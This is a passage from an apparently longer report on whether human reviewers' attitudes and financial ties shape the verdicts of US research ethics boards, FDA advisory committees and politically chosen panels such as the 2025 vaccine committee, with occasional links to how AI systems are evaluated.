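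The experiment is a limited guide to prior attitude because Ceci, Peters and Plotkin varied the proposals and inferred the boards' values from their verdicts. Those values also concerned what a study might find, rather than whether it would hurt its participants. The boards seem to have counted something against approval that the rules exclude, and no data on past studies could correct that. Even the Good Science Project's *How institutional review boards threaten groundbreaking research in higher ed*, which is highly critical of boards, calls the 1985 result "tentative evidence".

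A board may also be protecting its university rather than acting on its members' attitudes. Katz (2007), in *Toward a Natural History of Ethical Censorship*, collected cases of both kinds. At Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Mormon church, the board blocked an anonymous questionnaire about gay Mormons' attitudes to their church. Another researcher took the same design to Idaho State University, where the board found nothing wrong with it. At the University of California, San Francisco, researchers wanted to count the shops in a poor neighborhood that illegally sold single cigarettes. Although prosecutors had promised in writing not to charge anyone, the board consulted the university's lawyers and risk managers and blocked the study, on the ground that it would be unethical to give clerks an occasion to break the law. Katz is a committed critic who went looking for such cases,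 so they can't show how common the problem is. But if a board refuses a study because its university fears trouble, choosing members with different attitudes may change little.

### How far boards disagree

Boards also disagree about proposals with no obvious politics. In 1982, Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz asked 32 boards at major universities with medical colleges to review the same three protocols, and 22 did. Each protocol had serious ethical problems, a flawed design and an incomplete consent form. According to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, the verdicts varied and a substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs. Most boards objected to the consent forms, but they didn't consistently find the same defects. The chair of one participating board replied that judging scientific design wasn't a board's job, so some of the variation came from disagreement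 about what boards should review.

Local values can't fully explain such differences. *The Institutional Review Board as a Mirror of Scientific and Ethical Standards* (Rosnow, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues, 1993) reports that in the 1985 experiment, one university often approved a proposal unchanged while another in the same city amended or refused it. The interview study *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US* found that people on local boards often cited community values to explain why boards differ, but their examples seemed to depend more on local knowledge, such as knowing the investigator.

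The clearest evidence on how boards judge risk comes from pediatric research. Shah, Whittle and colleagues (2004), in *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards for Pediatric Research?*, asked 188 board chairs to classify the risk of the same procedures. Most (81%) said that a single blood draw carried minimal risk, roughly the risk of daily life or a routine checkup. They split over an allergy skin test: 23% called the risk minimal, 43% a minor increase over minimal, and 27% more than a minor increase. Among chairs who chose a category, two picked at random would agree about the skin test 36% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the three categories by chance.

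The classification matters because a board can approve a study that offers healthy children no direct benefit only if the risk is minimal. Above that level, the study needs a federal review, known as a 407 review after its section of the regulations. So about a quarter of the chairs would have allowed the skin test on healthy children and 70% would not. Investigators quoted in *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children* complained that some boards wrongly reject studies of healthy children and then refuse to refer them for federal review, and that researchers have no widely accepted way to appeal. Shah and colleagues concluded that some of the chairs' answers contradicted the available data on risk, but the survey didn't connect these mistakes to the chairs' attitudes.

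Disagreement alone doesn't show that reviewers have different attitudes. In the earlier worked example, two neutral reviewers who each misjudge 23% of systems would disagree on about 35% of them if their errors were independent. An enthusiast and a skeptic would disagree on about 65%. If two reviewers each independently reject a given system with probability *p*, they disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. A pair who disagree on most cases must therefore differ in their thresholds or in how they read the evidence.

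Telling a strict reviewer from an erratic one requires many cases from the same reviewer. The closest data for IRBs come from a survey by Bradford Gray, Robert Cooke and Arnold Tannenbaum (1978) of boards at 61 institutions. Fourteen percent of the boards had required changes to every study they reviewed, while 22% had required changes to a third or fewer. These differences seem too large to be mostly chance, though some boards probably received riskier studies than others.

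Members' attitudes might explain part of this. Rosnow and colleagues describe a 1991 survey in which Allan Kimmel asked psychologists to judge the costs and benefits of hypothetical studies. Those who put more weight on the costs tended to be women, to have recent doctorates in fields such as counseling or school psychology, and to work in jobs that provide services. Those who emphasized the benefits tended to be men who had trained longer ago in basic research fields and still worked in research. A university that fills its board with senior researchers may therefore unintentionally make it lenient. But nobody tracked how Kimmel's respondents voted on actual boards.

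Having a seat doesn't guarantee influence, either. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* describes interviews and surveys of the members who are there to represent outsiders. The 28 nonscientists on the National Institutes of Health's own boards felt that their colleagues listened to them. At academic health centers, nonscientist and unaffiliated members reported feeling unprepared and not respected. Formal votes may be a poor measure of influence, because boards rarely split. One hospital board reviewed 168 new protocols over a year in the early 1980s, deferring 13 and refusing none. It was unanimous in 97% of its decisions. Lay members' worries about protecting participants were among the reasons for deferral. On a board like this, a member's attitude would show up mainly in delays and requested changes, which a study of final verdicts would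 miss.

### Ties to industry

Researchers have measured board members' financial interests more directly than their attitudes. Eric Campbell and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Relationships between Institutional Review Board Members and Industry*, surveyed 893 members at 100 academic institutions, and about two thirds replied. Of those who replied, 36% had at least one relationship with industry, such as consulting, in the previous year. Fifteen percent said their board had reviewed a protocol sponsored by a company they had ties to, or by its competitor. Of these members, 58% said they always disclosed the conflict and 23% said they never did. About a third had voted on a protocol despite a conflict, including 19% who said they always voted.

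When Campbell and colleagues repeated the survey for a 2015 paper, about a third of members still had industry ties, but those with conflicts had become more likely to disclose them. This apparent improvement in conduct is mildly encouraging for a body that would rather manage its reviewers' interests than exclude people, though members may also have learned which answer sounds better. Neither survey compared the verdicts of members with and without ties, as researchers have done for votes on drugs.

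### Whether anyone was protected

Research ethics boards exist to protect participants, but there is almost no measure of whether they do. In a systematic review of 43 empirical studies of US academic boards, Lura Abbott and Christine Grady (2011) found that boards varied considerably in how they applied the rules and what they decided, but concluded that researchers still needed to find out how well boards protect people. Twelve years later, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the two federal agencies responsible for the boards had not assessed how effective they were, as the University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem* notes. The agencies can't learn much from inspections. The Department of Health and Human Services oversees about 2,300 US boards, but one of its agencies aims to carry out only three or four routine inspections a year, according to GAO. Those inspections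 check whether boards follow the law, which a board could do while making poor judgments.

Academic research has also mostly not measured how well boards protect research participants. Of the 198 papers in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (2015), 103 reported the views of board members, 45 analyzed who sat on boards, and only seven studied research participants. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) brings together studies of members and their expertise. But even a complete account of who serves can't identify which members serve best without a measure of how well participants are protected.

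Boards' actions are easier to observe than their effects. Charles Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 panels at large medical institutions. According to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, the panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases, but in half of the reviews they didn't compare the study's risks with its benefits. In the 1978 survey, Gray, Cooke and Tannenbaum found that revised consent forms were on average no more readable or complete than the originals. Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for measuring outcomes, since between 96% and 99% of board members and researchers in the same survey still agreed that review had protected participants at least to some extent.

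A second review can catch some false approvals. In the 1990s, the federal Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments reexamined 125 studies that government departments had approved and funded. Its reviewers rated each study's ethical concerns from 1 (none) to 5 (serious). They gave 14% of the studies a 4 or 5, all of which involved more than minimal risk. This suggests that the original reviewers missed a good deal, but the ratings are another group's opinion. If the second group was more cautious, it would have found problems whether or not anyone was in danger.

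Injuries would be better evidence, but *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US* points out that injuries caused by lapses in research ethics may be rare and hard to measure. False rejections are even harder to detect, because a study that never takes place produces no results and harms no participants. Rosnow and colleagues argue that boards should treat the decision not to do a study as an ethical choice with its own downsides. A board that wanted to do so would have little evidence to use, since nobody records what patients lose when it rejects a study.

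Ceci, Peters and Plotkin's experiment shows that boards can apply inconsistent standards, but not which of their decisions are wrong. If boards reject one proposal for its small sample and approve another with the same sample, the sample may have been too small for both studies or adequate for both, so either the approval or the rejection could be the mistake. Research on IRBs gives an appointing body good reason to expect different reviewers to reach different decisions, but no evidence about whether reviewers who are wary of research or keen on it make better ones.

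## US drug advisory committees: what predicts a vote

Committees of outside experts advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on drugs, vaccines and medical devices. Members vote publicly on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and transcripts record how each person voted and why. The committees often split, so their votes reveal more about individual members than those of research ethics boards, which rarely split. The transcripts are the richest source of observational evidence on how safety reviewers vote. But researchers have mostly studied members' financial interests, because members must disclose them and nobody records what members thought of a drug beforehand.

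### Who sits on a committee

GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) describes who sits on the committees. The FDA has about 30 of them, each covering a field such as cancer drugs or vaccines. Standing members serve terms of up to four years, and the agency adds temporary members when a meeting needs particular specialists. Each of the two committees that review opioids has 11 core voting members, one of whom represents consumers. A committee may also have a nonvoting industry representative, although in April 2025 the FDA's commissioner announced plans to remove them where the law allowed. Federal law requires the committees to have a balanced membership, but this requirement doesn't apply to the informal expert panels that the FDA convened in 2025.

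Before each meeting, members fill in a confidential form about investments, grants, consulting work and relationships connected to the topic. A member with a financial conflict cannot take part unless the FDA grants a waiver, which it can do if the interest is too small to matter or if the need for the member's expertise outweighs the conflict. The FDA can also issue an "appearance authorization" to a member whose relationships might make a reasonable person doubt their impartiality. It publishes waivers but keeps these authorizations confidential. For 17 meetings of the opioid committees between 2018 and 2025, the FDA sent 496 invitations and recorded 15 recusals, one waiver and seven authorizations. The waiver went to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms.

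Researchers can therefore study only the members whom the FDA allowed to take part. In *Testimony of Peter Lurie, MD, MPH*, Lurie (2024) told the agency that recusals seem to outnumber waivers, and that judging the system by its waivers overlooks the conflicts it screens out. Lurie used to work at the FDA and now runs an advocacy group, the Center for Science in the Public Interest. If the FDA screens out the worst conflicts, studies of the remaining ones will understate the effect money would have without screening.

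The form asks about finances and relationships, but a National Academies report from the early 1990s urged the FDA to ask about opinions too. *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter of that report, defines "intellectual bias" as being so convinced of an answer, or so publicly identified with it, that a member can't approach the matter with an open mind. It urged the agency to routinely ask members about their research interests and public positions, and to exclude anyone who had shown a lack of objectivity. An excluded member could still speak as a witness. This is stricter than the National Academies' own 2003 policy, which ordinarily treats a published position as only a potential source of bias. The chapter's authors thought intellectual bias was uncommon on FDA committees but cited no data.

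At a typical meeting, FDA staff and the company seeking approval (the sponsor) present their evidence and answer questions. Members then vote, and the FDA makes the final decision. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, cite federal data showing that the agency fully follows its committees' recommendations 84% of the time and partly follows them another 10%.

### Ties to drug companies

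*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) was an early study of whether members with financial ties vote differently. It covered 221 meetings that the FDA's drug center held from 2001 through 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict. Only 76 meetings had a usable yes-or-no vote on a specific product, and 34 of those votes were unanimous. For the split votes, Lurie and colleagues compared members with and without ties at the same meeting, so that differences in drug quality wouldn't distort the result.

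The FDA then commissioned a larger version of the study from the consulting firm Eastern Research Group. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) added committees on devices and biological products and extended the data to March 2008, covering 172 product meetings. These included 74 of the original 76, so the two studies aren't independent. The table shows how many times as likely members with a financial tie were to vote for the product as members without one, with 95% confidence intervals.

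| Member's tie | Lurie and colleagues | Ackerley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) | 0.85 (0.66–1.10) |
| To a competitor | 1.20 (1.12–1.28) | 1.13 (0.98–1.29) |
| To either | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | 1.07 (0.95–1.21) |

Members who consulted for a competitor leaned toward approval, even though they would gain, if anything, from a rejection. In a second test on the larger sample, they cast 95 votes in favor, compared with an expected 82.5 (95% interval 72.1 to 92.9) if they had voted like colleagues without ties. Members with ties to the sponsor leaned slightly against approval, though this could easily be chance.

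The FDA took the original results as a sign that members tend to vote against their financial interests. Lurie and colleagues suggested that their data included too few meetings with sponsor ties to detect an effect, or that the FDA had screened sponsor ties more strictly. They also suggested that a tie of any kind might be "a proxy for an attitude relatively favorable to industry", in which case researchers studying financial ties had been measuring attitude without meaning to.

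Neither study found that conflicts of interest often decided the outcome. Excluding every member with a conflict would have changed none of the recommendations in the original sample and 7 of 139 in the larger one. Six of those seven changes would only have made or broken a tied vote. The seventh would have reversed a 9–6 vote in May 2007 in favor of FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, for children aged one to four with no history of wheezing. The FDA approved it that September for children from the age of two. Lurie and colleagues found no relationship between the share of members with conflicts and the committee's decision. They wrote that each person with a conflict made a meeting 10% more likely to favor the drug, but this misreads their figure of 1.10, which describes how one member votes.

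Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) used far more data and separated financial ties into finer categories. It covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 through 2011. Members with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor as members with no ties. If members without ties split evenly on a question, about 60% of those with sponsor-only ties would vote for the sponsor. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no clear difference from those without ties (an odds ratio of 1.16). The largest effect was for members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, whose odds were 4.97 times as high. In AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*, Pham-Kanter describes the effect of an advisory role or ownership stake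 as a rise from 50% to 85%.

Later studies weakened the case that money in general predicts votes. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a consistent but weak positive relationship between conflicts and voting for approval when it used the FDA's narrow measure of conflicts. The relationship was negative and significant when it used a broader measure. Members' characteristics, especially their expertise, predicted votes better than either measure of conflicts.

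*Characteristics and conflicts of interest* (Khan, Elsolh and colleagues, 2021) found no significant association between sponsor ties and voting in 476 votes on stomach and bowel drugs. The odds ratio was 1.18, but the confidence interval ran from 0.56 to 2.39, so the study can't rule out an effect as large as the one Pham-Kanter found. Lurie also described a study he worked on at the FDA. It found no link between votes and the conflicts that the agency handles through appearance authorizations, but it also had limited statistical power.

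Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand (2026), in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and called the evidence on whether financial ties predict members' votes mixed. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who speak at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favorable testimony.

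### Whether a tie reveals an attitude

The results for public speakers show why a financial tie is hard to interpret. Sponsors pay for some speakers to travel to the meetings, and several people told GAO that companies recruit patients to speak. A company has no reason to bring a patient who thinks its drug is useless, so these speakers probably favored the drug before the company paid for their travel.

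A doctor on the committee might have joined a sponsor's advisory board because early results looked promising, and would then have voted for the drug even without being paid. Or the doctor might have started with no view and become loyal to the company. Pham-Kanter's odds ratio of 4.97 is consistent with both explanations, but they call for different remedies. Making the doctor give up the advisory role would remove the loyalty, but it wouldn't change an opinion the doctor already held.

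In Pham-Kanter's data, members who worked for many companies seem to have been less favorable than members who worked for one. If ties simply marked a pro-industry attitude, they should have been at least as favorable. The competitor results in the first two studies fit the attitude explanation better, but the negative relationship for Cooper and Golec's broader measure doesn't. An official who used industry ties to identify enthusiasts would apparently misclassify many people.

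Ties also reflect expertise. In *Experts and Financial Ties*, Kyle and Camara found that advisers with industry ties publish more and win more federal research grants. In their statistical model, advisers with ties tend to be both more inclined to vote for a drug and more skilled. Li similarly found that reviewers close to a grant application were both more biased and better informed. In Kyle and Camara's model, removing the ties has only a small effect on votes.

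In 2007 Congress capped the number of waivers that the FDA could grant to committee members with financial ties. Cooper and Golec found that members' average expertise then dropped sharply and that votes for approval increased. If financial ties had been the main source of leniency, approval votes should have fallen. However, the committees also changed their voting procedure in 2007, which makes the effect of the cap hard to isolate.

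Of these studies, an earlier version of Cooper and Golec's paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, comes closest to measuring opinion. It reports that associations with advocacy groups, as well as expertise, predicted a tendency to vote for or against approval. Joining an advocacy group is better evidence of a person's beliefs than owning shares, but some of these groups depend on drug companies for money. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) note in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to such links than to the finances of its scientific members.

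### What members' backgrounds leave unexplained

Canen and Iaryczower estimated each member's threshold directly from 10,390 votes by 1,647 members on 803 questions between 2007 and 2020. In their model, all members hear the same evidence, but their thresholds differ because they weigh false approvals and false rejections differently or start with different beliefs about the product.

We can't separate these two influences using votes alone, as the worked example at the start showed. Canen and Iaryczower separate them by assuming that members' jobs, education and gender affect how they weigh errors, while their publications, experience and employer's research ranking affect their starting beliefs. This is a reasonable way to organize the data, but a government scientist's starting beliefs may also differ from a university doctor's.

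Among members voting on the same question, scientists from government health agencies were about 6 percentage points less likely to favor approval, other things being equal, and physicians were about 2 points more likely to favor it. Women and men voted alike on most questions, but women were about 3 points less likely to vote yes on questions about the balance of risks and benefits. Estimated thresholds varied mostly by the product under review and differed little among members reviewing the same product.

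Members' attitudes may differ more than their estimated thresholds, which include only what the recorded characteristics predict. Those characteristics explained less than 1% of the variation in votes among members considering the same question, so an official can't predict much about a member's vote from a résumé. Attitudes toward the product could account for much of the remaining variation, as could chance or differences in how members understood the evidence. A questionnaire before the meeting would help to distinguish these possibilities.

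### Voting order and herding

Until 2007, FDA committee members voted one after another, so later voters knew how their colleagues had voted. Members now vote simultaneously by electronic ballot and give their reasons afterwards. According to Canen and Iaryczower, Newham and Midjord (2022) used this change to look for herding, in which members follow earlier votes instead of their own reading of the evidence.

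Herding can be rational. The neutral reviewer in the earlier worked example rejects 23% of safe systems when working alone. If another neutral reviewer votes no first, that vote is evidence of danger, and Bayes' rule lowers the second reviewer's cutoff from 0.75 to −0.07. The second reviewer then rejects 53% of safe systems. A third neutral reviewer who has heard two no votes rejects 68% of them. Three votes against a system therefore contain much less information than three independent votes would.

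This makes the first voter's attitude especially important. In the example, a neutral reviewer is 3.4 times as likely to reject a dangerous system as a safe one, while a skeptic is only 1.4 times as likely, because the skeptic rejects most systems anyway. If the other members mistake a skeptical first voter for a neutral one, they will give that person's no vote too much weight. A panel could avoid this by voting simultaneously or by having members disclose their leanings before the vote.

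Sequential voting also complicates the studies of financial ties, because most of the meetings in the first two took place before the switch to simultaneous voting. If a consultant for the sponsor voted yes first and persuaded several colleagues to follow, a comparison of members at that meeting would show little difference between those with and without ties, even though the tie had influenced votes in both groups.

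Committee members still largely agree when they vote simultaneously. In Canen and Iaryczower's data, which start when simultaneous voting began, 39% of questions produced a unanimous vote, and on average 86% of members voted with the winning side. Members hear the same presentations and discuss them before voting, so their judgments aren't independent.

### Whether the committees were right

In the gastrointestinal study by Khan and colleagues, the FDA approved 22 of the 23 uses that the committee favored, sometimes in modified form, and 3 of the 11 it opposed. This agreement is an imperfect measure of the committee's judgment, because the FDA gives members its own analysis before they vote and sees their vote before deciding, so each could have influenced the other.

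The FDA may also have a strong attitude. In November 2020, a committee considered aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, using a briefing document that the FDA and Biogen had prepared together. According to Lurie, a congressional investigation found that the two had collaborated closely for months before the meeting. The committee voted heavily against the drug, and the FDA approved it anyway in June 2021. A study that treated the FDA's decisions as correct would count the committee's vote as a mistake.

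Cooper and Golec also used the stock market to check for biased votes. According to Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, they reasoned that investors see almost the same evidence as the committee, so a biased vote should surprise them. Committees with conflicted members made up most of the sample but produced only 42% of the approvals that surprised the market. However, investors try to predict how a committee will vote, whether or not the vote will be right, so a biased vote won't surprise them if they already know that some members are biased.

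Canen and Iaryczower estimated the probability that each committee makes the correct recommendation. It was above 80% for seven of the 15 committees and below 50% for four. Each of those four was very good at either approving good products or rejecting bad ones, and poor at the other. Almost all of their disadvantage came from members' thresholds rather than the quality of the information they received. This is not strong evidence that thresholds matter, because "correct" did not mean that a drug later proved safe and effective.

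Canen and Iaryczower use what presenters said at the meeting to infer whether a product deserved approval. They trained a program on the phrases members used to justify their votes, then used it to score the presentations. If members generally found an unreliable kind of evidence persuasive, the program would count it as a sign of a good product. The estimates can therefore show that a committee responds to evidence differently from other committees, but they are weaker evidence that its decisions harm patients.

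In most simulations with the same model, cutting the time for questions and discussion made recommendations considerably less accurate. Replacing the members with government scientists or people from top research institutions helped some committees and hurt others.

Later safety problems would be a better test, but as Gaffney points out, Cooper and Golec didn't track which drugs were later recalled. A 2005 meeting on three painkillers, Vioxx, Bextra and Celebrex, suggests what such a study might find. Lurie and colleagues report that members who had consulted for the makers cast 93% of their votes in favor of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended against keeping two of the three on the market. Vioxx's maker had already withdrawn it because of heart risks, and within two months the FDA asked Bextra's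 maker to do the same. The meeting attracted attention because the gap was so large, and a single meeting can't show how often ties lead to worse votes.

Even a full study of withdrawals would detect only false approvals, so a member who voted against every drug would have a perfect record. To measure how well members tell good drugs from bad ones, researchers would also need to know how often members opposed drugs that turned out to be good, for example by checking which rejected drugs later succeeded in new trials.

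### MDMA and the dispute over enthusiasm

In 2024, people on both sides of a decision about MDMA (ecstasy) complained openly about attitude. On June 4, the FDA's committee on psychiatric drugs considered the drug as an aid to talk therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. The sponsor, Lykos Therapeutics, had grown out of a nonprofit that campaigned for psychedelic medicine. The committee voted 9 to 2 that the data did not show the treatment was effective, and 10 to 1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks, even with the FDA's proposed safety restrictions.

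Critics of the MDMA trials said enthusiasm had biased the evidence. Most participants could tell whether they had taken MDMA or a placebo, so their hopes for the drug could affect how they reported their symptoms. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a nonprofit that evaluates treatments, described concerns that therapists in the trials believed strongly in MDMA, and allegations that some had encouraged favorable reports and discouraged reports of harm. FDA staff also said investigators hadn't consistently recorded effects such as euphoria, which mattered for judging the risk of abuse.

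Lykos complained that too few of the panel's members were specialists in the subject and that the discussion had strayed beyond the scientific material. A panel that knows little about a therapy can misjudge it. But MDMA was illegal outside research, and many of the people with experience of the therapy had gained it in the sponsor's own trials or training. Appointing more of them would have added expertise and probably enthusiasm.

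Nobody measured the members' views beforehand, so the vote doesn't show that they began as skeptics. Their main objections were about features of the trials that anyone could check, such as participants guessing which treatment they had received. Those objections could be sound even if some members disliked psychedelics.

On August 9, 2024, the FDA declined to approve the treatment and asked for another large trial. The next day, the journal *Psychopharmacology* retracted three papers on MDMA therapy because of unethical conduct at one trial site, and Lykos soon announced it would cut about three quarters of its staff. The FDA published its rejection letter in September 2025. The FDA's agreement with the committee doesn't settle whether this was a false rejection, because members had read many of the same doubts in FDA staff's briefing papers before they voted. A new trial in which participants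 found it harder to guess their treatment would be much better evidence.

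## US panels picked for a known view: vaccines, medicines and climate since 2025

Since 2025, US officials have set up several scientific panels on vaccines, climate science and medicines for women. Critics accuse the officials of filling these panels with people who already agreed with them. Two of the disputes reached federal court, where they depended on the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972, which governs most committees of outsiders who advise the executive branch.

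### The balance rule

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) to make advisory committees more accountable to the public and reduce wasteful spending on them. A committee under the act needs a charter, and it ordinarily has to meet in public and release its papers. Its membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work it has to do. The agency must also guard against inappropriate influence from special interests and from whoever appoints the members.

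The act doesn't define a point of view, so agencies have to decide which ones matter. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccine use, has a written plan for this. According to the federal judge's order in the vaccine case, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), members need expertise in areas such as immunization or vaccine development, and the people who recommend nominees should consider a mix of backgrounds, including pediatrics, nursing, consumer issues and local health departments. A committee could meet all these requirements even if every member had the same opinion of vaccines.

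Courts leave agencies a good deal of discretion. *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler* (2020) challenged an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) directive that barred scientists with EPA grants from serving on the agency's committees. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, accepted that an agency can strike many different balances, but held that judges may still ask whether the balance is fair given the committee's job. Other judges have doubted that courts can apply the rule at all. In 2008, the Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge to some trade advisory committees because it found no meaningful standard for deciding which viewpoints they needed.

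The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) doesn't cover groups made up entirely of federal employees, and its regulations exempt people who advise an official individually rather than as a group. FACA would normally cover a committee of outside AI experts advising a federal agency, but not a team of government evaluators.

### The new vaccine committee

ACIP has unusual legal power for an advisory committee. Federal law requires insurers to cover the vaccines it recommends once the CDC adopts the recommendation. Federal law also ties Medicaid, veterans' benefits and a program that buys vaccines for children to ACIP's decisions.

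On June 9, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members. He said the committee would no longer be "a rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", according to California Insider's *Judge Blocks Appointees to RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel*. This amounts to a claim that the old members had a known bias toward approval, which would be a reason to appoint skeptics. But the old committee sometimes held back. When it considered extending the human papillomavirus vaccine to adults aged 27 to 45, it found that the benefits varied from person to person and that a routine recommendation would be expensive, so it left the choice to patients and their doctors. One example can't show that the old members had the right threshold, but a committee that approved everything would have recommended the vaccine for everyone in that age group.

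Kennedy named the first replacements two days after the dismissals, when he had been in office for less than four months, and named more in September 2025 and January 2026. Choosing members had previously taken about two years. In that process, the CDC asked about 30 medical and public health organizations for candidates, applicants submitted letters of recommendation and conflict-of-interest forms, and a steering committee reviewed the applications in depth. Kennedy also removed representatives of medical societies from the working groups that study the evidence before a vote, calling their organizations special interest groups.

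The new committee made several changes in its first six months:

- In June 2025, it voted for flu vaccines without thimerosal, a preservative that contains mercury.
- In September, it moved COVID vaccines from a routine recommendation to "shared clinical decision-making". Under a routine recommendation the default is to vaccinate, whereas here the patient and clinician decide case by case.
- At the same meeting, it advised against giving children under four the combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and postponed a vote on hepatitis B, as Lee (2025) reported in *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*.
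- In December, it voted 8 to 3 to leave hepatitis B vaccination, including the dose at birth, to individual decisions when the mother tests negative for the virus.

Some of the largest changes bypassed ACIP. On May 27, 2025, before he dismissed any of its members, Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. On January 5, 2026, the CDC cut routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 without consulting the committee.

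### The ruling of March 16, 2026

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, arguing that the new members lacked the necessary expertise, that most shared Kennedy's anti-vaccine views, and that he had improperly influenced the committee. The government replied that all the members had advanced degrees and came from a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds.

Murphy found that the groups were likely to win their claim that the committee wasn't fairly balanced. He concluded that only six of its fifteen members had any meaningful experience with vaccines. Six others had none, according to the record before him: a pharmacist, an obstetrician, a psychiatrist, a pediatric heart specialist, an emergency physician and a transplant surgeon. The remaining three had some relevant experience but not enough to count as experts. One was a professor of operations management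 whose only two papers on vaccines appeared within months of his appointment. Another had worked on early mRNA technology more than thirty years earlier.

The figure of six favors the government because it includes two members whom Murphy assumed were qualified. They joined in late February, after the groups had filed their motion. Only four of the thirteen members whose appointments were at issue had the experience he was looking for. But the government had given him little more than the short biographies on ACIP's website, and he acknowledged that better evidence might show more expertise.

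Murphy inferred imbalance from inexperience, reasoning that people who aren't experts can't represent the range of views among experts. By this standard, a committee is balanced if its views reflect those of the expert community. If nearly all vaccine experts support the existing schedule, a balanced committee will mostly support it too, and an official who believes the whole field is mistaken will see the rule as protecting the mistake. In AI, however, Field's survey found experts divided into two camps, so a panel that met the same standard would include both.

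Kennedy had also recruited members hurriedly, without the public notice or open application process that ACIP's rules called for. Murphy treated this as strong evidence that Kennedy had paid little attention to balance. He also found the changes likely to be arbitrary, because the government never explained why it had ignored its own procedures.

Because he had decided on these grounds, Murphy said he didn't need to consider the claim of undue influence. He also didn't decide whether the members' opinions of vaccines made the committee unfair. His ruling therefore leaves open what would happen if an official spent two years choosing fifteen accomplished vaccine researchers who all opposed the current schedule. Each of them would pass every test he applied to individual members, so a court would have to decide whether "points of view" means opinions.

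Murphy temporarily suspended the appointments of all thirteen challenged members, the votes they had taken and the January cuts to the childhood vaccine schedule. The government had proposed suspending only the least qualified members, but he thought this would amount to a court selecting the committee by veto. He also declined to ban the committee from meeting, though it could hardly meet with only two members left.

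### The appeal

The government appealed only the suspension of the members, leaving the stays of the votes and the January cuts in place. Its lawyers, Woodward and Zorn (2026), in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, made three main arguments:

- **The groups had no right to sue over membership.** Any harm to doctors or patients came from the CDC director's decision to adopt a recommendation, and from what insurers and patients then did. Who sat on the committee hurt nobody directly.
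- **An appointment is not a final agency action.** Courts can review only final actions under the law the groups relied on. A committee's advice binds no one until the director adopts it, and naming a member comes a step before that.
- **The remedy was too broad.** It suspended members whom Murphy hadn't found unqualified and left ACIP without the minimum number it needs to vote.

Woodward and Zorn also warned that the ruling would let judges check the credentials of advisers across the government. Murphy had partly answered this when he argued that an unfairly balanced committee harms the people its work directly affects even if a final judgment later removes its members, because the judgment can't undo what the committee has already done.

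At the hearing on October 6, 2026, some of the three appeals judges were troubled by the remedy. Chief Judge David Barron said that Murphy hadn't explained in his order why the law authorized blocking the appointees (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). Barron also found it hard to tell which harm the order was meant to prevent. Andrew Pincus, for the medical groups, said that the order provided important protection for public health. The government asked the court to lift the order so that Kennedy could reconstitute the committee, arguing that he couldn't safely appoint other people while a court might block those appointments too.

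ACIP had canceled two meetings by the time of the hearing and was likely to cancel a third. Woodward and Zorn pointed out that a newly licensed vaccine can't join the schedule without a working committee, and gave the example of an mRNA flu vaccine then before the FDA's advisers. A court that removes a badly chosen panel can therefore cause false rejections too, unless someone else is ready to do the panel's work. In August, meanwhile, Kennedy was looking for people to sit on the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, a separate body that had last met in 2024, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026).

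### The Climate Working Group

The Energy Department's Climate Working Group is in one respect a better test of the effect of reviewers' attitudes, because its members had long research records. Energy Secretary Chris Wright personally chose all five members: the climate scientists John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick. All were well known for arguing that mainstream climate science overstates the danger from greenhouse gases.

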